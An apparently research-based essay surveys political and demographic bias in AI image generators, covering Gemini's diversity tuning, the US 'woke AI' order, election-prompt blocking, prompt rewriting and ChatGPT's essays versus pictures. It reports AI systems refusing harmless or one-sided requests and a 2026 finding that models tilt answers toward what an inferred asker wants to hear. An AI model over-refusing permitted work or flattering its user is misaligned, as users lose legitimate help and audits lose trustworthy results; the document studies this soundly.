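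Theodosiou and colleagues took 28 captions from photographs in The Guardian and Al Jazeera and entered each once into both generators. This produced 56 pictures, although the abstract mentions only 28. Then 178 journalism students in Cyprus rated pictures for realism, aesthetics and impact, and the researchers analysed the ten highest-rated pictures from each generator.

The captions behind those 20 pictures are available, and 13 of them name civilians as visible subjects, such as "People mourn following the attack on the camp". The two pictures of mothers with children came from captions that specified a woman with a baby or children. The two pictures the researchers discuss under childhood came from captions about premature babies. No caption has a politician, soldier or Hamas fighter as its main subject. The study therefore reveals more about which captions the researchers used than about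 what the generators contributed to the pictures.

The ratings may have strengthened the pattern. The original news photographs alternated between scenes with and without people, so about half of the 28 captions should have described people. Among the 20 analysed pictures, the share was 65 percent. This could be chance with so few pictures, but a picture of a mother fleeing with her baby is also likely to score higher for impact than one of a damaged church.

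Theodosiou and colleagues suggest two other causes: training data that contain many humanitarian photographs of suffering civilians, and content rules that restrict pictures of identifiable political figures. Such rules could affect a prompt that names a prime minister, but they don't explain the missing combatants, because DALL-E 3 drew Israeli soldiers and masked Hamas fighters when Elhosary asked for them.

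Details that differ from the captions are better evidence of what the generators added. One caption describes a woman who escaped an attack with her children and had to step over "mutilated and burned body parts". Theodosiou and colleagues describe the resulting image as a mother running with her children in a ray of light. Content rules or ChatGPT's prompt rewriting could have removed the bodies, though the caption only reports what the woman said. Nobody asked for the ray of light, so the system must have added it.

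Each generator made one picture from another caption, which describes a woman walking past the place where a rocket from Gaza had landed in Tel Aviv. The researchers say that the civilians' clothing generally marks them as Palestinian, but some figures wear Western clothes, and the women in these two pictures may be among them. If they are not, the generators replaced an Israeli scene with a Palestinian one, which would be a more important omission than the missing politicians. Coding each picture against its own caption would show whether this happened. To test whether the generators also leave out combatants and leaders, the researchers could add captions from the same two outlets that describe Israeli troops, Hamas fighters or political leaders, and see whether these people appear in the pictures.

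## Candidates, parties and historical figures: refusals and developer adjustments

Content rules and prompt rewriting could explain several features of the war pictures, but outsiders can usually only guess how a developer has adjusted its system. Google's chatbot Gemini is an exception. In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people about three weeks after introducing it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

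Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all of one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for prompts where a range is wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

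An audit would detect the unwanted range of people by counting who appears in the pictures, but it would have to count refusals to detect the excessive caution. Raghavan doesn't give rates for either fault, and auditors can't estimate them from the pictures users posted, because people post the strangest ones.

The right baseline also depends on the prompt. No single mix of people is correct for "a person walking a dog", but historical records show who served in the German army in 1943. The same tuning can therefore be defensible for one prompt and produce a factual error for another, and an audit that pools the two kinds of prompt would obscure this difference.

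### The executive order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Two of its three examples of bias concern images. In one, a model, probably Gemini, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the other, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.

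Despite these examples, the order applies directly only to large language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language, so a separate image generator falls outside it. The case of a chatbot that writes instructions for an image generator is less clear, because those instructions are also text.

The order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can make such judgements visible by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A hidden instruction to diversify pictures would therefore be a bigger problem under the order than a published one.

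The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Under the order, nobody has intentionally encoded a judgement if a generator draws every surgeon as a White man because of its training data, but a developer who corrects the pattern might have.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask vendors for basic documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model. In an optional second tier, they may request the results of bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics. They may also ask what kinds of output the filters restrict, which would help anyone studying refusals. For image generators, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable"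 when deciding which documents to request.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns this into a contract clause. Contractors must test for systematic ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous prompts where feasible, and must recheck compliance every year. The department counts image generators as generative AI, but the clause is mandatory for them only if the agency decides the rules should apply. Neither document sets a number of prompts, lists which features of an image to record or defines how large a difference counts as bias.

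Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups raised almost the opposite concern about draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The draft let the government judge models by its own benchmarks but didn't explain how to measure neutrality. A published codebook with mirrored prompts would address part of both complaints, because outsiders could repeat the test.

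Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA issued its rules for new contracts on 1 October 2026. The rules included changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon has also sent guidance to its buyers.

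### Candidates without their names

*Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* (Kayser-Bril) describes a test that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ran before the European election of June 2024. The team asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of every German candidate from the main democratic parties. It used four harmless prompts, such as one for a speech to a crowd, in both English and German. The total of 8,700 pictures implies about 360 candidates.

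The generators failed to produce a picture only 40 times, nearly always for German prompts, which is less than 1 percent of the German requests. OpenAI's announcement in January that DALL-E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, had suggested there would be far more refusals.

Prompt rewriting helps explain why there were so few refusals. When the team asked for Hannah Neumann giving a speech, DALL-E 3 received a request for "a blonde female politician", so it didn't refuse, but it didn't try to draw Neumann either. A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling having dinner with staff became a long description that gave him four companions, two women and two men, each of a different ethnicity. Programmers could see these changes, but users of the ordinary interface could not. A coder who recorded Häusling's companions would have been measuring OpenAI's rewriting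 rather than how the generator portrays him or his party.

Names also affected the images. The generators added Turkish, Armenian and Thai flags to some pictures and showed some women in headscarves. For certain names they produced angry people who seemed close to violence, which Kayser-Bril considers a possible sign of anti-Muslim bias. He chose not to count such features because age, gender and race are hard to judge from a picture.

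Since every candidate had the same four prompts, another researcher could use the data to compare parties, but the comparison might be misleading. A party with more Turkish-named candidates would probably get more Turkish flags, even if party affiliation had no effect on the images. Comparing candidates with similar names would be safer.

### Which prompts platforms blocked

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tracked refusals over time in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They collected 200 headlines about eight American politicians, six of them Democrats. GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph, then paraphrased the request. The researchers sent all 400 prompts to three platforms every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024.

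| Platform | Share blocked | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL-E 3) | 17% | usually 15 to 20% a week |
| Stability AI | 15% | almost none until late October, then about 64% until two weeks after the election |
| StarryAI | 0% | no change |

In its stricter weeks, Stability AI blocked 96 percent of prompts about members of the presidential tickets and 31.5 percent of prompts about the other four politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's stated policy. Two audits a week apart could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the company.

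OpenAI's rewriting removed the politicians' names from about 99 percent of the prompts it let through. Tim Walz, for example, became "a Caucasian male politician". The rewritten prompts still had a weekly average of at least 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, but that measure is of little use here because it barely changes when a name is removed. A researcher who scored DALL-E 3's pictures of Trump and Harris for candidate frames would have been comparing an unnamed man with an unnamed woman.

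OpenAI's blocking was also partly random. Greene and colleagues report that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the paraphrase only 25 percent of the time. This fits their other figures only if it means that OpenAI blocked both versions in 25 percent of the pairs where it blocked at least one. In that case, when OpenAI blocked one version, the chance that it also blocked the other was about 40 percent, compared with 17 percent if the two decisions were unrelated. By the same calculation, OpenAI and Stability AI blocked the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance.

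Only three prompts failed in every week. All three came from headlines in conservative outlets (Newsmax, the Gateway Pundit and the New York Post) that portrayed Democrats negatively. Their subject matter could explain the failures without any protection for one party, since the prompts mention a coup, drugs and sex, and sexual harassment, any of which could trigger a filter. Three-quarters of all the prompts were about Democrats, so three chosen at random would all be about Democrats 42 percent of the time. Sending the same accusations with Republican names would be a fairer test of party bias.

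### Refusals as missing data

When a system refuses a prompt, the auditor loses a picture that might have changed the result. Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts for left-wing rallies and 100 for right-wing ones, and coders record whether each picture shows a clash with police. If a filter blocks some of these prompts, it can create or hide a skew between the two sets of pictures.

| | Filter creates a skew | Filter hides a skew |
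|---|---|---|
| Clashes without the filter, left | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Clashes without the filter, right | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Clash pictures the filter blocks | 30, all left | 40, all right |
| Clashes in the remaining pictures, left | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Clashes in the remaining pictures, right | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

In both cases, the percentages would mislead even if the coders made no errors. Refusals distort the percentages unless they are unrelated to what the missing images would have shown. That is unlikely, because developers build filters to block particular content.

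The auditor can't recover the missing pictures but can calculate how much they might change the result. In the right-hand column, the right-wing prompts gave 10 clashes and 40 refusals, so there would have been between 10 and 50 clashes if no prompts had been refused. The left-wing prompts gave 20 clashes, which is within that range, so the two sides may not be as balanced as they appear. Forty refusals on one side and none on the other would also be a skew. ChatGPT's refusals of right-wing themes are a real example of uneven refusals.

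Prompt rewriting is harder to notice than a refusal because the auditor receives an image. When DALL-E 3 drew an unnamed politician instead of the requested candidate, the auditor still had no image of that candidate.

### When every party gets the same picture

A system can also seem balanced because it draws much the same thing for everyone. For *Benefits and Limitations of Using GenAI for Political Education and Municipal Elections*, Fischer, Abdelrahim and Poitz (2025) illustrated the programmes of eight parties before the 2025 municipal election in Dortmund. Language models translated each programme into English, summarised it and listed five ways it would change the look of the city. The open generator FLUX.1 schnell then drew Dortmund with those changes. The researchers did the same with the parties' answers to a voting advice questionnaire, producing five pictures per party from each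 source, or 80 in all.

The pictures looked much alike, with bright daylight, similar viewpoints and plenty of greenery. Much of the similarity arose before the generator drew anything. The five changes listed for the conservative CDU included "green infrastructure" and "expanded green spaces", which could easily have come from the Greens. The generator left out some of the remaining differences, such as solar panels. Others, such as affordable housing, are hard to show in a picture.

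The pictures based on the questionnaire were even more alike. Every party had answered the same questions with only approval or rejection, and Fischer and colleagues suspect that the questions influenced the language model more than the answers did. If so, a party that rejected more bicycle parking could still get a picture showing many bicycles.

Fischer and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, but a coder comparing such pictures would probably find little skew too. That finding would be accurate, but it would be little evidence that the system had treated the parties fairly, because the pictures leave out most of what the parties disagree about. Nor is the omission necessarily neutral, since it benefits a party whose plan is unpopular. A simple check would be to ask people which party each picture belongs to. If they are right only one time in eight, the pictures contain no recognisable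 political differences, and their balance is not evidence of fairness.

An earlier project, bundestagswahl.ai, used ChatGPT to illustrate programmes for Germany's national election, and its pictures differed greatly between parties. National programmes may differ more than municipal ones, or ChatGPT may have exaggerated the parties' reputations. Running both systems on the same programmes would help distinguish between these explanations.

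### Photographs, storyboards and comics

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* covers newer generators, including GPT-Image-2 and two Gemini models. The researchers left out political orientation and four other traits because they were hard to show visually or available in only one language. Their results concern stereotypes about age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class.

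Each prompt describes two people without making clear who did what. In one, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a cab, and one of them struggles with the app. A picture is biased if it shows the grandfather struggling, counter-biased if it shows the grandson struggling, and neutral if it doesn't make clear which one does. The figures are averages of the published results for the four commercial models.

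| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of non-neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Both biased and counter-biased pictures were more common in storyboards and comics than in photographs. A comic usually has to show who did what, so few pictures stay neutral. Counter-biased pictures increased proportionally more, so stereotypes made up a smaller share of the non-neutral pictures in comics than in photographs. The researchers nevertheless conclude that storyboards and comics carry more bias.

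However, the codes don't capture everything. When a truck driver let people down, the pictures showed confusion or incompetence, but when an optometrist did, the story attributed the failure to a heavy workload. A political comic could similarly excuse one party's failure but not the other's, and a codebook that recorded only who failed would miss the difference.

The two open models in the study, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, produced neutral pictures about 94 percent of the time. The researchers think this is mainly because the models follow instructions poorly, so, as with the Dortmund pictures, a lack of detail could easily be mistaken for fairness.

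Missing pictures may matter here too. Each result should be based on 70 pictures, but the percentages imply that 82 of the 1,680 expected from the commercial models are missing and none from the open models. Refusals are a likely reason. For GPT-Image-2's English photographs, the published 18 percent comes from 11 biased pictures out of 62. If the eight missing pictures had all been biased, the figure would be 27 percent, close to the 29 percent for its English storyboards but still clearly below the 40 percent for its English comics.

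The study also gave the same situations to text models. GPT-5.5 wrote biased stories for 33 percent of the English prompts and 14 percent of the Korean ones. The pattern was reversed in GPT-Image-2's photographs, of which 18 percent were biased in English and 28 percent in Korean. The samples are small, but they suggest that the stereotypes in a company's pictures do not simply match those in its text.

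### Party labels in the prompt

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* used prompts that named an ideology, such as "a photo of a republican person", and recorded the race, gender, age and body type of the people in the pictures.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Democrat | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Republican | Flux-1, Democrat | Flux-1, Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Male | 66% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
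| Senior | 74% | 74% | 10% | 100% |
| Overweight | 0% | 26% | 40% | 100% |

Both models drew fascists only as White men. About half of the communists Stable Diffusion drew were East Asian, while 90 percent of Flux-1's were White and 90 percent were overweight.

Some of the difference between the parties reflects the population, since Republican voters are on average older and more often White than Democratic ones. But population figures can't justify showing every Republican as an overweight senior. The body types also look unflattering compared with Flux-1's other pictures, which showed overweight people in 14 percent of images for positive attributes such as "smart" and 32 percent for negative ones such as "ignorant". The share of overweight people was above 32 percent for both parties, but much further above it for Republicans.

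FLUX.1 models had seemed bland in the Dortmund study and neutral in the storyboard study. Neither study's prompts to the generator named a party or an ideology, so neither study could have revealed this skew.

The wording of the ideology prompts makes the results harder to interpret. "A democratic person" can mean anyone who believes in democracy, while "a republican person" more readily suggests the American party. The study's text also implies that Stable Diffusion's Democrats were not mostly male, but its table shows that 66 percent were. The coders didn't record facial expressions, flags or camera angles, so most of the evidence concerns demographic stereotypes rather than visual framing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and Flux-1 from 2024, and newer generators may draw the two parties differently.

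## ChatGPT's essays and pictures on 19 political themes

Chatbots' answers to political questions usually lean left, so their pictures might be expected to as well. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested this in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* by asking ChatGPT for essays and pictures on the same 19 American political themes. Both leaned left on average, and the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, publicised the finding that "image generation mirrored textual biases". It is much less certain that the pictures leaned left because the text did.

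### Three versions of each theme

The themes came from a quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that sorts people into political types. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, reduced each question to a theme of at most five words, such as "government size and services". It then wrote 60 one-paragraph opinion essays on each theme, 20 each from a "general perspective", a left-wing perspective and a right-wing perspective.

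Another language model, RoBERTa, scored how close each general essay was in meaning to each left-wing and right-wing essay, which gave 400 comparisons per side for every theme. A theme counted as leaning left if its general essays were closer, on average, to the left-wing ones. Motoki and colleagues use the general version to represent what most people would get from ChatGPT, since most don't ask for a political perspective.

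They made the pictures on ChatGPT's website in January and February 2024, starting a new chat each time. They asked for "an artistic representation" of each theme from the same three perspectives and got one picture for each combination, 57 in all. ChatGPT wrote a detailed description for every request, and DALL-E 3 drew it.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then compared the three pictures for each theme. It decided whether the general picture's message was closer to that of the left-wing or the right-wing picture, explained why, and scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored the written descriptions in the same way. Gemini couldn't score the pictures because it refused to analyse any that contained people.

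### Results for text and pictures

The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing essays on four, and equally close to both on two. If each of the 17 untied themes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5 percent of the time. The general essays leaned furthest left on government size and offensive speech, and furthest right on US military supremacy and American superiority. On government size, they shared words about the environment and access to health care with the left-wing essays.

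For the pictures, GPT-4V's similarity score averaged 23.9 points higher for the left-wing version than for the right-wing one, with a standard error of 6.3 and a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 37 points. The gap for the descriptions was similar, at 26.6 points as scored by GPT-4 and 25.5 as scored by Gemini. The gap varied a good deal between themes, with a standard deviation of about 28 points for the pictures.

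The table gives the scores for two themes that leaned in opposite directions.

| Judge | What it compared | Government size: left | Government size: right | Military supremacy: left | Military supremacy: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | pictures | 75% | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | descriptions | 85% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | descriptions | 80% | 20% | 70% | 50% |

For government size, the general and left-wing pictures were colourful and showed a government in harmony with the people. The right-wing picture was a gloomy black-and-white scene of an oppressive government and a poor population. For military supremacy, the general and right-wing pictures showed aircraft carriers with advanced fighter jets, while the left-wing picture showed a technological Grim Reaper surrounded by military equipment and peace protesters.

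### What the similarity scores measure

In both examples, the general picture resembles the version from the side that tends to approve of the theme's subject. The left is usually more favourable to government services, and the right to military supremacy. ChatGPT may simply have made an attractive picture of almost any subject unless the request called for criticism. If so, the measured lean depends on how GPT-4 worded the themes. The left more often supports "racial-ethnic equality" and "transgender acceptance", so a cheerful picture of either would probably count as left-leaning.

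This can't explain everything, since the general essays on offensive speech also leaned left and few people favour offensive speech. But the explanation would be easy to test by rewording the themes. If a general picture of "limited government" resembled the right-wing version, ChatGPT's default would be approval of the subject rather than support for the left.

A caricature on one side can also make a neutral picture look partisan. Suppose we could place pictures on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and the general picture was at 0. If the left-wing picture was at −3 and the right-wing one at 8, the general picture would be closer to the left-wing one, and Motoki and colleagues' method would count it as leaning left. The bleak right-wing picture of government may have had this effect.

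Caricaturing one side is also a political skew, but it affects different people. Users who ask for a right-wing picture would get a crude version of their views, while those who don't mention politics could still get a balanced picture. To tell the two kinds of skew apart, researchers could compare ChatGPT's pictures with ones that left-wing and right-wing organisations publish themselves.

The instructions to the judge may have exaggerated the differences. GPT-4V had to choose a side and justify the choice before giving scores, which probably pushed the scores apart even when the left and right pictures were about equally similar to the general one. Motoki and colleagues also list the pictures in the order general, left, right and don't mention swapping the last two. Language models that compare several options often favour one because of its position, so a preference for the second picture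 would look like a left lean. Position didn't decide every case, because GPT-4V preferred the third picture for military supremacy.

One picture per perspective is little evidence about a single theme. When the same researchers gave GPT-4 the Pew quiz, its average answers took about 100 rounds to stabilize, and on some questions they first moved from one side to the other. Pictures probably vary at least as much. The average over 19 themes is more reliable because random differences partly cancel out, and its standard error already reflects them. But the figures of 75 and 30 percent for government size come from only three pictures, and a second set might have scored quite differently.

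The study also used GPT-4 for too many steps. GPT-4 named the themes, wrote the essays and scored the descriptions, while ChatGPT, which used GPT-4, wrote those descriptions and a closely related model scored the pictures. Motoki also declares that OpenAI paid him less than $10,000 in 2023 to test GPT-4V. Gemini's scores showed almost the same average gap, which suggests that using a judge from the same model family wasn't the main cause of the gap. However, Gemini's scores differed on which side the general version resembled for three themes, including military supremacy, and Gemini was never given the pictures.

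Nobody coded the pictures for composition, facial expressions or crowd size. A similarity score of 75 percent could reflect bright colours, smiling faces, a flag or the choice of subject, which would have different political meanings. The study therefore measures whether pictures resemble one another, but not how they frame an issue. The online appendix contains all the pictures, so two people could still code their framing with a standard codebook.

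### Refusals on race and gender identity

ChatGPT refused to draw three themes from the right-wing perspective: racial and ethnic equality in America, racial disparities in society, and transgender acceptance. It said such a picture could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. It refused none from the left-wing perspective. The scores for these three themes are based on a more moderate right-wing picture, which probably made the measured left lean slightly smaller.

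Three refusals on one side and none on the other are weak statistical evidence. If refusals were equally likely on either side, all three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time. OpenAI also blocked election prompts somewhat randomly in 2024, so repeating each request would have been useful. But all three themes concern race or gender identity, and ChatGPT gave a reason related to their content, so an uneven rule is more plausible than chance.

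Urman and colleagues later found that DALL-E 3 and the newer GPT Image 1.5 disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places. They did not compare left-wing and right-wing requests.

### Whether the pictures follow the text

Essays and pictures can lean the same way on most themes without any connection between them. If the essays leaned left on three-quarters of the themes and the pictures on four-fifths, independently of each other, they would still lean the same way on 65 percent. Showing that the pictures follow the essays would require the themes with the most left-leaning essays to also have the most left-leaning pictures. Motoki and colleagues say that the two generally agree, but they don't report a correlation, and 19 themes would give only a rough one.

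They also say that the left lean is stronger in the pictures than in the text. The scores can't support this comparison because RoBERTa scored the essays on one scale and GPT-4V, which was told to choose a side, scored the pictures on another. The essays and pictures may also have come from different versions of GPT-4, since the essays came from version 0314 through OpenAI's API and the pictures came from the public website.

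The descriptions provide better evidence. GPT-4's judgements of the descriptions and GPT-4V's judgements of the pictures favoured the same side on every theme, and the average gaps were nearly equal. DALL-E 3 therefore probably added little political lean beyond any already in the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it.

This still doesn't connect the pictures to the essays. ChatGPT might write balanced arguments about government but describe a cheerful scene when asked for a picture of it. A useful comparison would be to give the themes alone to a generator that doesn't rewrite prompts. If its pictures lean left by the same amount, the lean can't depend on ChatGPT's descriptions.

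### How a lean in text could reach a picture

Prompt rewriting is the most direct route, and most of the evidence for it comes from pictures of countries. Urman and colleagues found that naming a country tended to change the picture more when it changed the rewritten prompt more. The link was weak for DALL-E 3 and GPT Image 1.5 (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.28) and moderate for Google's Imagen 4 (0.50). Depending on the system, 33 to 46 percent of the terms that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest probably came from the image model or from errors by the software that described the pictures.

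A single word in a prompt can visibly affect the picture. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined how OpenAI rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2 percent of the rewritten prompts for pictures that the researchers labelled "impractical", and in 4.7 percent of the others.

Rewriting prompts can also reduce a skew. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models revise prompts for Stable Diffusion and Flux. The pictures became more diverse and closer to population statistics, especially with less advanced generators. The effect therefore depends on what the developer tells the language model to do, and a left-leaning chatbot does not necessarily produce left-leaning descriptions.

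Some image generators use a language model to encode the prompt as numbers, following fixed instructions that the user doesn't see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of this kind with four that use simpler text encoders, running 1,024 prompts ten times on each. The generators with language models showed more demographic skew at every level of prompt detail. The generators also differ in other ways, such as size and training data, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the language models caused the greater skew.

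Changing the hidden instructions is a better test, because everything else stays the same. When Park and colleagues removed the instructions, the encoded prompts had weaker associations with gender. When they substituted instructions written to avoid stereotypes, the pictures became less skewed. They also turned the encoded prompts back into words and found that the people in these texts matched the people in the pictures 64 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. Unrelated texts and pictures that each showed men 80 percent of the time would still agree on gender in 68 percent of cases.

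In other systems, a single model produces both text and pictures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* that the text and pictures can still lean differently. In these systems, the language model writes a sequence of codes, and a decoder turns the codes into a picture. Liu and colleagues compared the codes for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a professor", with those for the same prompts with a gender added. The neutral codes were closest to the codes for the gender that the model usually drew, so the skew was already there before the decoder made the picture.

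Yet such a model's pictures can differ from its text. One of the models, Janus, often declined to identify people in a given occupation as men or women. Its pictures were still very one-sided, with a gender bias of 0.87, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. Liu and colleagues trained another model, VILA-U, on pictures with equal numbers of men and women. Learning to describe these pictures reduced the gender bias in its own pictures only from 0.89 to 0.83, while learning to generate them reduced it to 0.27.

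If political skew behaves in the same way, a developer could train a chatbot to give balanced answers on immigration without changing how it draws immigrants, and an audit of its text would miss any skew in its images.

A lean can also grow while the generator is producing the picture. *FairFlow* (2026) studied generators in which the text and the emerging picture influence each other at every step. It found signs of a feedback loop in which a stereotype in the half-finished picture alters the model's internal version of the text, which then strengthens the stereotype in the next step. A slight lean in a description could therefore become an obvious one in the picture.

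Finally, text and pictures may lean the same way because the articles and captioned photographs in the training data come mostly from outlets with similar politics. Both kinds of output could then reflect those politics without either influencing the other. None of the experiments on these routes measured left-right lean, so they show only how a political lean could spread.

### Words and photographs in the news

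Newspapers and websites also combine text and pictures, and the two often frame a story differently. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) collected about 500,000 American news articles with their images from May 2023 to April 2024. One AI model labelled the text and another labelled the pictures, using the same 15 general frames, such as economy, crime, security and quality of life. On average, an article's text had 3.6 frames and its picture had 1.3.

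For many frames, articles that used the frame in their text were more likely than chance to use it in their picture too. But the text and pictures also differed in many ways. Articles about immigration often discussed crime, the economy and relations with other countries, while their pictures showed migrants in camps or people giving speeches. In war coverage, pictures consistently emphasised security and defence even when the text was about policy or law. In immigration coverage, right-leaning outlets emphasised security more than others in both text and pictures.

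Some of the mismatch between text and pictures must come from labelling errors. When two researchers labelled 600 pictures by hand, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.39, far below the 0.67 threshold. The model matched at least one of their labels on 84 percent of the pictures, but a label counted as correct if either researcher had used it.

The match seems closer when researchers compare whole outlets instead of single articles. In *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan studied more than 60,000 pictures of 30 American politicians from 20 outlets. They trained a model to predict which outlet had published a picture, then used a generator to make versions of the same picture with and without a smile. If adding a smile to a picture of a Republican raises the predicted probability that it came from Fox News,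 Fox News probably favours flattering pictures of Republicans.

By this measure, the Daily Mail, Fox News and Newsmax favoured Republicans, while The Washington Post, USA Today and The New York Times favoured Democrats. The results agreed with existing rankings of the outlets' politics that don't use pictures. An outlet can therefore have a consistent political lean even if many of its photographs don't match the articles beside them. ChatGPT's essays and pictures may similarly lean the same way overall but differ on particular themes, which is another reason to report results for each theme as well as the average.

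### Who seems to be asking

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* showed in spring 2026 that the political lean of a model's text depends on who appears to be asking. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the six models' default answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70 to 77 percent of the time, but this fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican. When the asker appeared to be a progressive Democrat, the answers moved left only about an eighth as much as they had moved right for the Republican.

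The researchers then asked the models to describe the likely asker of a prompt that gave no identity. The answer was a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. In a separate test, the models predicted 75 percent of the time that this unidentified asker wanted the Democratic answer, close to the 87 percent for an openly progressive asker. Saying that the question came from an academic auditor changed the answers very little. This suggests that text audits partly measure a model's prediction of who is asking and what that person wants to hear.

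A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always accurate, so these answers don't prove that the guess causes the lean. Part of the difference between the two political identities also arises because a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers can't move much further left. Many ordinary users may also see the default lean, since prompts from an "ordinary American" or a student doing homework gave results much closer to the default than to the conservative condition.

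Motoki and colleagues' prompts sound like an audit. When they request a picture, they even tell ChatGPT that the result should count as the choice of a "hypothetical persona", not as its own opinion. A user who wants an illustration for a newsletter wouldn't write this, and might get a different picture. The 2026 study didn't test their version of GPT-4 or any pictures, so it is unknown how much this wording affected their results.

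### Newer systems

Recent tests of text still find that most models lean left, but the result depends on the task. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which had models play roles in political scenarios, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. A Washington Post analysis, reported in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), found that ChatGPT frequently gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini nearly always presented both sides. Yet in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish political issues, GPT usually wrote balanced or ambivalent text when given neutral prompts.

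No later study seems to have measured left-right skew in both the text and the pictures of one system, even where a single model produces both. The research on the war in Ukraine used different systems for text and pictures. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* compared text and image models from the same companies, but left out political orientation. Balestri cites earlier audits of ChatGPT-4o that found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content, with similar differences in its pictures. Those audits examined what the system blocks and did not test whether its essays and pictures lean the same way politically.

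To test whether the political slant of ChatGPT's pictures follows that of its essays, a researcher could request both on the same themes, either without stating an identity or as a conservative Republican, and repeat each request many times. The essays should move sharply to the right when the request comes from a conservative Republican. If the pictures don't also move to the right, they don't simply follow the text.

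## Designing an audit of left and right: a worked example

A fairly small audit can test whether image generators treat left and right differently. The example below uses 20 political topics and 480 pictures. Nobody has run this audit, and all its results are invented.

### Twenty pairs of prompts

Each topic has one pair of mirrored prompts, such as "a rally for gun rights" and "a rally for gun control". The auditor sends both to three generators and requests four pictures each time:

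20 topics × 2 sides × 3 generators × 4 pictures = 480 pictures

An auditor should take the topics from an existing list, such as a pollster's questionnaire, because one who chooses freely may pick topics where a skew seems likely. The auditor must also decide in advance which side of each topic counts as left. That is easy for guns or abortion but harder for trade tariffs, which have supporters in both American parties.

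Mirrored prompts are rarely perfectly symmetrical. "Rights" is a warmer word than "control", so a friendlier picture of the gun-rights rally may be due to the word rather than the political cause. A second pair, "a rally for looser gun laws" and "a rally for stricter gun laws", would help check this. Both prompts should also describe a rally for something, since "against" may produce angrier faces than "for".

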